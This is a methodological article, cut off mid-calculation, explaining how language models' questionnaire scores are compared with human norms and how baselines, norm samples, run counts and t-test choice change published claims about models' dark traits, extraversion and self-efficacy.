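# Comparing language models' questionnaire answers with human norms

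## What a norm is, and what a significance test on repeated runs tests

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure personality, mood and symptoms in people. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer the same questions, so researchers now compare their scores with human ones. A study usually repeats the test a few times, averages the results and reports that the model is more agreeable, more hostile or less anxious than people. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), for instance, reports lower anxiety and depression in models than in the people it compared them with, but higher scores on several aggression and hostility scales.

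To judge a simple claim such as "the model scores above the human average on agreeableness," a reader needs to know which humans supplied the average, how much their scores vary, how the researchers put the questions to the model and how often, and what calculation the word "above" is based on.

### From answers to a percentile

A typical personality questionnaire presents short statements and asks how accurately each one describes the respondent, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). On an agreeableness scale, "I sympathize with others' feelings" is forward-keyed, meaning that agreement raises the score, while "I insult people" is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement lowers it. Under the scoring rule of the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of such items, forward-keyed answers keep their value, reverse-keyed answers are flipped (a 5 becomes a 1, a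 4 becomes a 2), and the total is the scale score. A ten-item scale therefore gives a raw score between 10 and 50.

Flipping the scores of reverse-keyed items matters because of response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says. Suppose a respondent answers 4 to everything. The first scale in the scoring key of IPIP's 50-item sample questionnaire has five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items, so the respondent's total is 5 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 30, the midpoint. On a scale of ten forward-keyed items, the total would be 40, which looks like a high score even though the respondent may not have read the items.

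A raw score means little by itself. Oosterhuis, van der Ark and Sijtsma (2016), in *Sample Size Requirements for Traditional and Regression-Based Norms*, give the example of an eight-year-old boy who makes 15 correct substitutions in a minute on a test of processing speed. The score becomes useful once one learns that 22% of his peers score lower, which puts him within normal limits. That percentage comes from a norm, which consists of the mean, spread and percentiles of scores in a described group of people, called the normative sample.

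With a norm in hand, a raw score converts into a z-score:

z = (score − human mean) / human SD

The human SD is the standard deviation of scores between people in the normative sample, roughly how far a typical person's score is from the mean. The rest of this section uses an invented example in which 400 people took a ten-item agreeableness scale, with a mean of 38 and a human SD of 7.5, and a model scores 41. The model's z-score is (41 − 38) / 7.5 = 0.4. If the human scores follow a bell curve, about 66% of people score lower, which puts the model at the 66th percentile. Under IPIP's advice on interpreting individual scores, anything within half an SD of the mean can count as "average", a range that includes about 38% of people and this model's score.

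All of this depends on the 400 people in the normative sample. The American testing standards, quoted in *Norms and Standardized Scores*, require norms to "refer to clearly described populations", including groups with whom test users would ordinarily want to compare their own test takers. The European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA) adds in its *Model for the Review, Description and Evaluation of Psychological and Educational Tests* (2025) that the sample should resemble its population in such things as age, education and testing conditions. EFPA considers samples of fewer than 200 people too small for most purposes. Even with 200 people, the norm's mean has a standard error of about 0.07 SD, and the tails are estimated less precisely. Oosterhuis and colleagues found normative samples ranging from 122 to 96,582 people in 65 tests that a Dutch review committee had assessed.

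IPIP publishes no norms. Its *Information about Norms and Data Sets* tells users to be "very wary" of ready-made ones, because it is rarely clear what population a sample represents, and recommends that researchers compute means and SDs in their own group. It also warns against one online data set of 19,719 people whose documentation doesn't make clear whether high scores on a scale mean neuroticism or its opposite, emotional stability. A researcher who used that data set's averages as the human norm could get the direction of a difference wrong.

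Oosterhuis and colleagues describe norming as locating a person within the population that person belongs to, but a language model belongs to no population of people. "The human average" is therefore the average of whichever group the researchers chose, and a model can score above one group's average and below another's.

### How a model produces an answer, and why two runs differ

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a number for every candidate token, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities. The next token then comes from a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If aᵢ is the number for option i, then

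probability of option i = exp(aᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ/T)

Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the most likely answer. Suppose that at T = 1 a model has a 70% chance of answering "4" and a 30% chance of answering "5" on each of ten items, after reverse-keyed answers are flipped. At T = 0.5 the split becomes about 84 to 16, and at T = 0 the answer is always 4. The average total falls from 43 to 41.6 to 40. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation of repeated totals falls from about 1.4 points to 1.1 to 0. Temperature, which has no counterpart in a human test taker, therefore changes both the model's score and its apparent consistency.

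In practice, setting the temperature to 0 does not quite remove the randomness. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, points out that hosted models still vary a little because users cannot control batching or hardware, although Lin (2027) describes temperature 0 as deterministic in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models. The remaining variation occurs mostly on items where two options are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the same pattern in the underlying probabilities when it compared several kinds of graphics chip. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the older model gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature 0, and llama3.1-8b in about 9%. At 0.7, almost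 every run gave a new text. These figures count any change of wording, which happens much more easily than a change from 4 to 5 on a rating scale. Researchers also cannot always choose the temperature, since GPT-5 does not let users set it (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025).

A run is one complete administration of a questionnaire to a model. Researchers commonly either paste the whole questionnaire into one prompt or ask each item in a fresh context. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) used a separate model call for every item in one set-up, which was demanding enough that it avoided repeated runs on the longest questionnaire, with 300 items. The choice of method affects the spread of results across runs. In fresh contexts, a chance answer of 5 on one item doesn't affect the others. In a single prompt, the model generates later answers from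 text that includes its earlier ones, so one early answer can shift the rest. Lin adds that consistency within such a conversation may just reflect the tendency of generated text to continue as it began.

Two runs with the same wording, settings and model version can differ because of random sampling and hardware effects, and these differences can change later output in the same context. Rewording the instructions, reordering the options or an unannounced update by the provider will also change scores, often by more. A researcher who repeats one prompt ten times will not see this second kind of variation.

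### Three kinds of spread

The human standard deviation (SD) measures how much people's scores differ from one another. The run SD measures how much one model's scores vary between repeated runs under the same set-up. The spread between prompts or between models shows how far a result depends on the researcher's wording or choice of model.

The human counterpart of the run SD is the standard error of measurement, not the human SD. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines the standard error of measurement as the standard deviation of one individual's scores over repeated administrations under identical conditions, and adds that such data "cannot generally be collected". People remember the questions and get bored. With a model, anyone can collect the data in minutes, but the resulting SD measures how inconsistent the model is, not how much people vary.

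Designs often mix these sources. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested twelve open models with three system prompts, three temperatures and three runs of each combination, giving 27 outputs per item. This is more informative than 27 repeats of one prompt, but a single standard deviation over all 27 outputs would combine the effects of wording, temperature and chance. *MindShift* (2025) used the MMPI, a clinical inventory, and normalised the scores against a population of language models because models and people have such different scale means. A high score there means high for a language model and no longer reflects a comparison with people.

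People also confuse standard deviation with standard error. The standard deviation (SD) describes how scattered the observations are, while the standard error describes how uncertain their mean is. For independent observations, the standard error equals SD / √n. In *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, Habibzadeh (2025) gives the example of blood sugar readings from 36 people with an SD of 30, which makes the standard error 30 / √36 = 5. Measuring more people would shrink the standard error but leave the SD at about 30. Habibzadeh adds that many authors report the standard error to make their data look less variable.

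Suppose the invented model scores 40, 41, 41, 41 and 42 in five runs. The mean is 41, the run SD is 0.71 and the standard error is 0.71 / √5 = 0.32. A 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 40.1 to 41.9. The average of many more runs of the same set-up would probably fall within that interval. Repeating the runs does not change the human SD of 7.5.

### What the t-tests compare

A t-test divides a difference between means by a standard error. Write m for the model's mean over n runs and s for the run SD, and write h for the human mean over N people and S for the human SD. Three versions turn up in this literature:

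- One-sample: t = (m − h) / (s / √n)
- Student: t = (m − h) / (pooled SD × √(1/n + 1/N)), where the pooled SD is √[((n − 1)s² + (N − 1)S²) / (n + N − 2)]
- Welch: t = (m − h) / √(s²/n + S²/N)

Each test has a null hypothesis, the statement it can reject. In the one-sample test, the null hypothesis is that the model's long-run average, under exactly this prompt and these settings, equals the fixed number h. This test treats h as exact and does not use the human SD. In Student's test, the null hypothesis is that the long-run average of the runs equals the human population average, and the test assumes that runs and people have the same spread. Welch's test has the same null hypothesis but allows the spreads to differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least as far from zero as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true.

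Cohen's d leaves out the sample size and expresses the difference in standard deviations: d = (m − h) / pooled SD. For a one-sample test, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) gives the shortcut d = t / √n, which is equivalent to dividing m − h by s alone. Here is the invented example under each formula.

| Calculation | Divides the 3-point difference by | Result |
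| --- | --- | --- |
| One-sample t-test | 0.32 | t = 9.5, p = 0.0007 |
| Student's t-test | 3.36 | t = 0.9, p = 0.37 |
| Welch's t-test | 0.49 | t = 6.1, p < 0.0001 |
| d from the run SD | 0.71 | d = 4.2 |
| d from the pooled SD | 7.46 | d = 0.4 |

Depending on the test, the same five runs and the same 400 people give anything from no detectable difference to a near-certain one. Student's test gives such a different result because the 400 people dominate the pooled SD, so the formula treats the five runs as if they varied as much as five people. Lakens recommends Glass's Δ as the effect size when the standard deviations differ substantially. It divides by the SD of only one group, usually the control group. People are the natural control group here, which gives an effect size of 0.4. The 4.2 is about five times Cohen's rule-of-thumb value for a "large" effect (0.8), but only because the model's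 answers vary so little between runs.

Statisticians disagree about which t-test to prefer. Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) recommend Welch's test as the default because it controls false positives better when spreads differ. De Winter, in the data set for a paper titled *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test*, replies that equal means with unequal spreads is often an implausible null hypothesis, and suggests tests that compare whole distributions. Neither recommendation helps much when comparing a model's repeated runs with human norms. A comparison of whole distributions would mostly detect that runs vary less than people do, which is already known.

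The tests also assume independent observations, which Delacre, Leys and colleagues (2020) list first among the assumptions of Student's test. Lin says that repeated completions in fresh contexts may count as independent draws from one model's output distribution, but not as independent participants, because they share the same network, training and constraints. Five runs give five observations of one model under one prompt, and adding more runs does not increase the number of models or prompts sampled.

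### Three questions behind "above the human average"

The z-score and the percentile show how unusual the model's score would be for a person. Repeated runs matter here only because they make the estimate of the model's score more precise. In the example, the middle 95% of people score between about 23 and the top of the scale, so 41 is well inside that range. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) plots each model's repeated scores against a shaded band for the human 95% range, with a line for the human mean.

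The one-sample and Welch tests address the narrower question of whether this model's average under this prompt differs from the human average. Here it does, by about three points. The difference is real, but a significant result is easy to obtain because a model's long-run average will almost never exactly equal a published human mean. The standard error shrinks as runs accumulate, so with enough runs nearly any gap becomes significant in a one-sample test.

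Readers usually conclude that the model has more of the trait, for example that it is more agreeable. None of the formulas above can establish this. That would require some reason to think the model has the trait at all, and then evidence that the questionnaire relates to the trait in the same way in models and in people, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Lin compares this to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water, where it returns the same maximum reading every time. Repeated measurements would give a tiny standard error and a very small p-value against normal body temperature, but they would still give the wrong temperature for the water.

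## Dark personality scores above the human average

Some comparisons with human norms compare two averages without a significance test. *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) compared five models this way and reported that all five showed a darker personality than the average person. The comparison omits the score a respondent would get without reading the questions, and adding it changes what several of the results mean.

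### How the models got their scores

The questionnaire was the Short Dark Triad (SD3) by Jones and Paulhus. It measures three traits with nine statements each: Machiavellianism (a manipulative attitude), narcissism (excessive self-love) and psychopathy (lack of empathy). Respondents rate each statement from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The score for each trait is the average of its nine ratings, after reversing the ratings for statements worded in the opposite direction to the trait.

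Li and colleagues tested GPT-3, three OpenAI successors trained to follow instructions (InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and Meta's Llama-2-chat-7B. All five are long out of date and matter here only as an example of the method. Each prompt listed the five answer options in words, gave one statement and asked for a choice and a reason. Because the order of the options can affect a model's answer, the researchers used all 120 possible orders and drew three answers for each at temperature 0.7. This produced 360 answers per statement and 9,720 per model, a large number for this literature. They then used a set of rules to convert the text into numbers. For example, they counted an answer that merely repeated the statement as "agree", which raises the score on any forward-keyed item.

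The human average is the mean of the average scores from ten published studies with 7,863 participants in total, including studies of bullying, people starting businesses and people who post selfies.

| Respondent | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, ten studies | 2.96 (0.65) | 2.97 (0.61) | 2.09 (0.63) |
| GPT-3 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 |
| InstructGPT | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
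| GPT-3.5 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 1.85 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 3.31 | 3.36 | 2.69 |
| *Random answers* | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| *"Slightly agree" every time* | 4.00 | 3.33 | 3.56 |

The two rows in italics and the conversions below into human SDs and percentiles are not in the paper. The conversions use rounded published figures and assume that human scores follow a bell curve.

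Fourteen of the fifteen model scores are above the human average. The exception is GPT-4's psychopathy score, which is 1.85, compared with a human average of 2.09. Li and colleagues mention this exception in the body of the paper, but they write in the abstract that all models score higher than people.

### The respondent who never reads the statements

The midpoint of the scale, 3, is above the human average on all three traits, so a respondent can score above average while ignoring the statements. Picking one of the five options at random gives an average rating of 3. Flipping a reverse-keyed rating turns r into 6 − r, which also averages 3, so every trait score comes out at 3.00 in the long run. Ticking "neither agree nor disagree" throughout gives exactly 3.00. So does a model that always picks the first option, because the 120 orders put each option first 24 times. Permuting the options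 is a sensible precaution because it stops the order from favouring one end of the scale, but it also turns a habit of picking by position into a midpoint score.

The random respondent scores trivially above the human average on Machiavellianism and narcissism (by 0.04 and 0.03 points). On psychopathy the margin is 0.91 points, or about 1.4 human SDs, which would put the random respondent at the 93rd percentile. The human average is low because most people reject statements like "Payback needs to be quick and nasty", so a respondent who ignores the statements scores well above it.

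GPT-3 scored within 0.13 points of the random respondent on every trait. Li and colleagues point out that its psychopathy score exceeded the human average by 0.84, but random answers exceed it by more. GPT-3 was also close to random on their other personality test, the Big Five Inventory, where its five scores ranged from 2.93 to 3.30 on a scale from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues interpret these scores as little compassion, limited orderliness and higher volatility. A random respondent would fit the same description, because its score of 3.00 on each trait is below the American averages for agreeableness (3.78) and conscientiousness (3.59) and slightly above the one for neuroticism (2.90).

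GPT-3 may not have answered entirely at random. With 3,240 answers per trait, random answers would nearly always average within 0.05 of 3.00, so its 3.13 on Machiavellianism is a little too high for pure chance. The rule that counts repetitions as agreement could explain this, as could a slight lean towards agreeing. On two well-being scales in the same study, GPT-3 clearly leaned towards disagreeing, scoring 21.3 and 10.0 where random answers would give 32 and 20. Still, its SD3 scores give little reason to call it dark rather than mostly unresponsive to what the statements said.

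Among the later models, GPT-4's psychopathy score of 1.85 is far from 3.00, and InstructGPT scored half a point above 3.00 on Machiavellianism and narcissism. These models were therefore responding to something in the statements, though it is less clear what. Agreeing raises the score on all nine Machiavellianism statements, compared with six of nine for narcissism and seven of nine for psychopathy. A lean of just 0.19 points towards "agree" would therefore produce GPT-4's Machiavellianism score without any manipulative attitude.

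Eight of those nine statements are also worded as maxims or claims about people in general, not as descriptions of oneself. A cautious assistant might well endorse "It's not wise to tell your secrets" as advice.

Even taken at face value, GPT-4's scores would be unremarkable in a person. It scored 0.35 human SDs above the human mean on Machiavellianism (the 64th percentile), 0.66 above on narcissism (the 74th) and 0.38 below on psychopathy (the 35th). The Machiavellianism and psychopathy scores are within half an SD of the mean, the range IPIP suggests calling average.

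### What the bracketed figures measure

Those percentiles treat the figures in brackets as human SDs. Li and colleagues describe them as something else, namely the standard deviations of the ten studies' means. But a footnote explains that they ran no significance tests because they had only the reported mean and standard deviation for the human scores, which sounds like the spread between people. (A Welch test needs only means, SDs and sample sizes, so this was not really an obstacle.)

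The bracketed figures are probably SDs between people, and the description of them is probably a mistake, though confirming this would require checking the ten original papers. Averages of large samples normally vary much less than individuals do. For ten study means to have an SD of 0.65, they would have to run from roughly 2 to 4 on a five-point scale. PsyToolkit's *short dark triad* page, which takes its norms from Paulhus's website, gives means of 3.1, 2.8 and 2.4 with SDs of 0.76, 0.88 and 1.0. Its means differ from those of Li and colleagues by 0.14 to 0.31, and its SDs are somewhat larger than theirs.

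If the description is wrong, the human mean for Machiavellianism has a standard error of less than 0.01 and can be treated as a fixed number. If the description is right, the standard error is 0.65 / √10 = 0.21, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 2.5 to 3.4. Four of the five models fall inside that interval, and only InstructGPT would still be clearly above the human average. GPT-4's percentile among people would also be unknown, because the 0.35 would compare GPT-4 with the averages of human samples, about a third of which would be higher than its score.

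How a model compares with the human average also depends on the norm used. Borchert, who wrote the SD3 script for the testing platform Millisecond, reports that norming data on Paulhus's website come from 387 undergraduates. PsyToolkit's figures presumably come from the same data. Against PsyToolkit's norm, the random respondent scores slightly below average on Machiavellianism and 0.6 SDs above average on psychopathy, rather than 1.4. The same GPT-3 answers place it at the 70th percentile on psychopathy instead of the 91st.

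### One norm, two verdicts

*Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), by a different team, found that GPT-4 scored below the human average on every SD3 trait, the opposite of the earlier paper's conclusion. It tested nine models on the SD3 as part of a larger benchmark and copied the human figures exactly from the earlier paper.

| GPT-4's score | Li and colleagues | Percentile | Li, Huang and colleagues | Percentile |
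| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machiavellianism | 3.19 | 64th | 2.44 | 21st |
| Narcissism | 3.37 | 74th | 2.78 | 38th |
| Psychopathy | 1.85 | 35th | 1.44 | 15th |

The first team saw a "relatively negative personality pattern" in its models, while the second concluded that GPT-4 shows fewer dark traits and is more trustworthy.

The human average was the same, so it can't explain the reversal, but almost everything else differed. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a test and must answer, listed the options in words and asked for a reason. Li, Huang and colleagues told it that it was a helpful assistant, said the statement "may or may not apply to you" and allowed only a number from 1 to 5. They also set the temperature to 0.5 instead of 0.7, and may have used a different version of GPT-4.

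Option order probably accounts for only part of the difference between the two studies. Averaging over all orders pulls any answer that depends on order towards 3.00, which might explain why psychopathy was 1.85 in one study and 1.44 in the other. It can't explain the other two traits, where the averaged scores are on the opposite side of 3.00 from the other study's. The wording, the request for a reason or the model version must have changed those scores, but the two papers differ in too many ways to tell which.

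The second study also seems to rest on far fewer answers. Every score in its SD3 table is a multiple of 1/9 (2.44 is 22/9, rounded), except two that are multiples of 1/8. This suggests that each score averages single answers to nine statements, with one answer missing in those two cases. If so, raising two answers by one point each would have lifted GPT-4's narcissism score to 3.00, above the human average.

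Some models in the same table did answer at the midpoint throughout. ChatGPT and Mistral-7b scored exactly 3.00 on Machiavellianism with a spread of 0.00 across statements, as did Llama3-8b on narcissism, so they must have scored 3 on every item. These scores are still slightly above the human average. ChatGPT's psychopathy score of 2.88 is around the 90th percentile, yet its mean and spread imply a 3 on seven of the eight statements that counted and a 2 on the other. Li, Huang and colleagues interpreted ChatGPT's small spread as a sign of a personality more stable than the human average, but the human figures in that comparison measure differences between people (or between studies), not how evenly one person answers nine statements.

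Barua, Brase and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychology of GPT-4*, gave the model the Dirty Dozen, a shorter questionnaire rated from 1 to 9, and collected up to five sets of answers at each of three temperatures. GPT-4 averaged between 1.65 and 2.00 on Machiavellianism, against a human average of 3.78, and between 2.83 and 3.85 on narcissism, against 4.88. A random respondent would score 5.00, above both human averages, so ignoring the statements can't explain GPT-4's low scores. Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, tested GPT-3.5 several times over about six weeks with a set of tests that included the SD3. Its results on the personality measures varied a good deal between sittings, so a single sitting may not be enough to draw a conclusion.

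In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested seven unmodified models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, five times each before training models to be darker. The unmodified models averaged 2.73 for Machiavellianism, 2.65 for narcissism and 2.16 for psychopathy. Compared with the ten-study human norm, they scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism but slightly higher on psychopathy, roughly the reverse of what Li and colleagues found for GPT-4. They scored below PsyToolkit's norm on all three traits.

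Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, still cite the original finding as suggesting "persistent dark personality patterns". They also call it inappropriate to give human questionnaires directly to models, and use a test built from realistic scenarios instead.

### Why models seemed to resemble certain groups

Random answers have also misled researchers who compare models' opinions with the public's. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people. They used the probability each model assigned to the letters A, B, C and so on as the next token, rescaled to add up to 1, instead of sampling answers.

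With the options in their usual order, the content of a question had little effect on the models' answers. Americans split almost evenly on the question about sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, yet a given model's answers were about equally mixed on both. All the models favoured the letter A, the small ones most strongly. When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", which begins more English sentences than "A" does, the small models favoured "I" instead. For GPT-2, reversing the two answers to the question about sex changed which sex seemed over-represented.

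Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over the possible option orders, as Li and colleagues had done. For base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, the averaged answers were almost exactly uniform, with every option equally likely, whatever the question or model size. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but were still closer to uniform than to the answers of the US population or any state's population. GPT-4's answers came nearest to the census, but were closer to it than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

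To see how this produces false resemblances, take the measure they used for the distance between a model and a group, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

distance = Σᵢ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / gᵢ)

where pᵢ is the model's probability for option i and gᵢ is the share of the group that chose it. If the model is uniform, every pᵢ is the same, so the distance depends only on the group. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question 50/50. Its distance from a group that splits 55/45 is about 0.005, and from a group that splits 90/10 about 0.51, a hundred times as far. The model seems to share the first group's outlook, but so would a coin.

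This matches earlier findings. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models were most aligned with lower-income, politically moderate and Protestant or Catholic Americans, and poorly reflected people over 65 and the widowed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked the same opinion polls and found that, within each demographic category, the well-matched groups had the most uniformly distributed answers, while people over 65 and the widowed had the least.

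The pattern also held on opinion surveys with around 1,500 and 2,300 questions. This weakens the objection that a model has no sex or health insurance, so spreading its answers evenly may be the most sensible way to answer a census. A better reason for caution is that the method uses only the probabilities of the answer letters, which may not match what a model writes when it answers in full. Li and colleagues scored written answers, so the census result makes near-random scores on the SD3 more plausible but doesn't demonstrate them.

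### Which baselines to include

A comparison with a human norm should report, next to the human average, the mean and spread of the scores a random respondent would get under the same scoring rules and with the same number of answers. Computing these takes a line of arithmetic or a short simulation. A respondent who always picks the midpoint has the same mean on the SD3 but no spread, so the answers to individual items are needed to tell the two apart. A third baseline should be a respondent who tends to agree with statements regardless of their content, because on a scale like Machiavellianism that tendency can look exactly like the trait. It would also help to show the model the answer options without the statement, which measures its own response habits instead of assuming they are uniform. A second human norm would help too, because switching to PsyToolkit's changes the percentiles a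 lot.

A score that matches a baseline may still reflect the respondent's views. Someone with moderate views scores around 3.00, as does someone who strongly agrees with half the statements and strongly disagrees with the rest. A score far from every baseline shows only that the answers depend on the statements. The model might be agreeing with good advice, adopting the role the prompt suggests or reproducing answers from its training data.

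A model might also behave quite differently outside the questionnaire. In the benchmark by Li, Huang and colleagues, Mixtral-8x7b scored 2.14 out of 5 on extraversion, well below the midpoint and the human average of 3.39. When they asked it to describe how it would act in a social situation, two language models rated its answer 5 for extraversion.

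## PsychoBench and its t-tests on ten runs per model

In *Who Is ChatGPT?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave five language models PsychoBench, a set of thirteen questionnaires. They ran every questionnaire ten times per model. Unlike Li and colleagues, who compared averages without a significance test, they used t-tests to compare the results with published human scores. They concluded, among other things, that language models tend to be more extraverted than the average person and generally have more negative traits.

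The models were GPT-4, ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), the older text-davinci-003 and two sizes of Llama 2. Their scores don't show how current systems would score, but the printed figures are detailed enough for a reader to redo the tests and see what affects the results.

### Thirteen questionnaires and ten shuffles

The questionnaires include the Big Five Inventory, the Dirty Dozen, and scales for sex roles, job interests, optimism, emotional intelligence and self-efficacy (belief in one's ability to cope with difficulties). For each run, Huang and colleagues shuffled the statements, listed them in a prompt and told the model that it was a helpful assistant who could reply only with numbers. They set the temperature to 0 for OpenAI's models and to 0.01 for Llama 2, which did not accept 0.

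PsychoBench then compares each model with people in two steps. The first is an F-test, which uses the ratio of the two groups' variances (the squares of their SDs) to check whether the variances differ. The second is Student's t-test, which assumes equal variances, or Welch's t-test if the F-test found a significant difference. The significance level is 0.01 throughout. The results tables give means and SDs but no t or p values, so readers have to redo the calculation to find out which differences were significant.

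At temperature 0, ten repeats of an identical prompt would give almost identical answers, so the spread between PsychoBench runs must come mostly from shuffling the questions, with a little from hardware effects and, for Llama 2, from sampling. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of people with language models, reruns PsychoBench on Llama-2-13b with the temperature fixed at 0 and ten random seeds for the question order. The run SD here measures how much a model's score depends on the order of the questions.

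The dependence could be large. On the neuroticism scale of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 24, GPT-4 averaged 3.9 with a run SD of 6.0. The human SDs were 5.8 for men and 5.1 for women. Since scores can't go below 0, GPT-4's ten scores must have been lopsided. For example, nine runs scoring 2 and one scoring 21 would give exactly these figures, and the average would then describe none of the ten runs.

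*AIPsychoBench* (2025), a later benchmark that compares models with people, also sets the temperature to 0, on the grounds that finding a subject's stable characteristics requires minimising randomness in the answers. This removes one source of variation, but GPT-4's neuroticism scores suggest that a lot can remain.

### Whose average

Huang and colleagues took their human scores from published studies, usually a different one for each questionnaire. These are some of the normative samples:

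| Questionnaire | People who supplied the norm |
| --- | --- |
| Big Five Inventory | 1,221 people aged 16 to 28 in three Chinese provinces (Guangdong, Jiangxi and Fujian) |
| Dirty Dozen (dark traits) | 470 psychology undergraduates in the southeastern United States |
| Bem Sex Role Inventory | 151 workers in Montreal |
| General Self-Efficacy Scale | 19,120 people aged 12 to 94 in 25 countries |
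| Life Orientation Test (optimism) | 1,288 people in the United Kingdom |

A footnote says that "human norm" and "average human" refer to "specific human populations rather than representative samples of global data". But the results section compares the models with "the general human population" on a scale about ethnic culture, even though the human scores came from Hong Kong students preparing to go abroad on exchange.

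A model's profile across the questionnaires therefore compares it with more than one group. The "people" in "more extraverted than people" are young people in southern China, and those in "darker than people" are American psychology students.

The Big Five norm is also hard to trace. Huang and colleagues say it comes from six high schools in China, but cite a 2003 study by Srivastava and colleagues. That study's participants were 132,515 adults aged 21 to 60 who took the inventory online, according to Macmillan's *Average Big Five scores vary somewhat with age and sex*, a textbook figure based on the study. An average age of 20 doesn't fit a high-school sample very well either. The figures may come from a sound Chinese study, but the citation doesn't lead to it.

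A smaller slip is in the age listed for the men in the Montreal sample, 36.89 ± 1.11 years. If 1.11 were an SD, nearly all of them would be between 34 and 40. It is probably a standard error, which for 75 men would imply an SD of about 9.6 years. The human SDs for the questionnaire scores look plausible.

Self-efficacy shows how much the choice of people can matter. The scale has ten statements rated from 1 to 4, for a total between 10 and 40. PsychoBench's norm comes from the 25-country study *Is General Self-Efficacy a Universal Construct?*, published in 2002. Schwarzer, in *General Perceived Self-Efficacy in 14 Cultures*, gives separate averages for a range of groups, including students in Tokyo and Costa Rica, British arthritis patients and older people in Seoul. Llama-2-13b scored 30.4, which puts it in very different places depending on the comparison group:

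| Normative sample | Human mean (SD) | Llama-2-13b's percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 430 students in Tokyo | 20.2 (6.2) | 95th |
| 19,120 people in 25 countries | 29.6 (5.3) | 56th |
| 953 students in Costa Rica | 33.2 (4.4) | 26th |

The percentiles, which are not in any of these papers, assume a bell curve and use rounded figures, with men and women combined for Tokyo and Costa Rica. Under PsychoBench's two-step procedure, Llama-2-13b would count as significantly more self-confident than the Tokyo students (t = 5.2) but not significantly different from either of the other groups.

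The Tokyo students may not have been so much less confident than the Costa Ricans, because the two groups may have used the rating scale differently. The 25-country study found that the questionnaire measures a single dimension in every culture, but comparing averages requires measurement invariance, which is a stronger condition. Schwarzer likewise describes the 14-culture comparison as mainly a study of the questionnaire rather than a truly cross-cultural one.

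The norm hardly matters for some results. GPT-4 scored 39.9 on self-efficacy, above the average of every group Schwarzer lists. But a respondent would score 40 by fully agreeing with all ten statements, and ChatGPT scored 40.0 in every run when told to play a psychopath.

Even within a single normative sample, whether a model scores above average can depend on the comparison group. On one emotional intelligence scale, Llama-2-13b scored 128.6, above the men's average of 124.8 but below the women's average of 130.9. Huang and colleagues nevertheless head that part of their results with the statement that language models have notably higher emotional intelligence than the average human.

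A broader norm would help with some of this. *The geographic distribution of Big Five personality traits*, for example, reports Big Five Inventory results from 56 nations. A researcher who pooled many countries would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

### GPT-4's extraversion, with ten runs and with a hundred

If we accept the norm, the only question is whether GPT-4 scored above it. On extraversion, GPT-4 averaged 3.5 with an SD of 0.5 across runs, and the 1,221 young people averaged 3.2 with an SD of 0.9. The calculations below are not in the paper and use these rounded figures.

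The F-test comes first. The ratio of the variances is 0.9² / 0.5² = 0.81 / 0.25 = 3.24. With only ten runs, the ratio would have to exceed about 5.2 to be significant at the 0.01 level, so the procedure leads to Student's test:

- pooled SD = √[(9 × 0.25 + 1,220 × 0.81) / 1,229] = 0.898
- standard error = 0.898 × √(1/10 + 1/1,221) = 0.285
- t = (3.5 − 3.2) / 0.285 = 1.05, p = 0.29

GPT-4 is not significantly more extraverted than the people in the sample.

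Now suppose Huang and colleagues had done 100 runs and got exactly the same mean and SD. The variance ratio is still 3.24, but with 100 runs anything above about 1.5 is significant. The procedure now leads to Welch's test:

- standard error = √(0.25/100 + 0.81/1,221) = 0.056
- t = (3.5 − 3.2) / 0.056 = 5.3, p = 0.0000003

GPT-4 is now significantly more extraverted, with a p-value below one in a million, although the model hasn't changed. It still scores 3.5, a third of a human SD above the human mean, which would put a person at about the 63rd percentile.

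Rounding doesn't explain the reversal. The unrounded gap could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, and each SD could be off by 0.05, but t would still be between about 0.7 and 1.5 with ten runs and between about 3.3 and 7.8 with 100.

Two things happened at once, and running both tests on both numbers of runs separates them:

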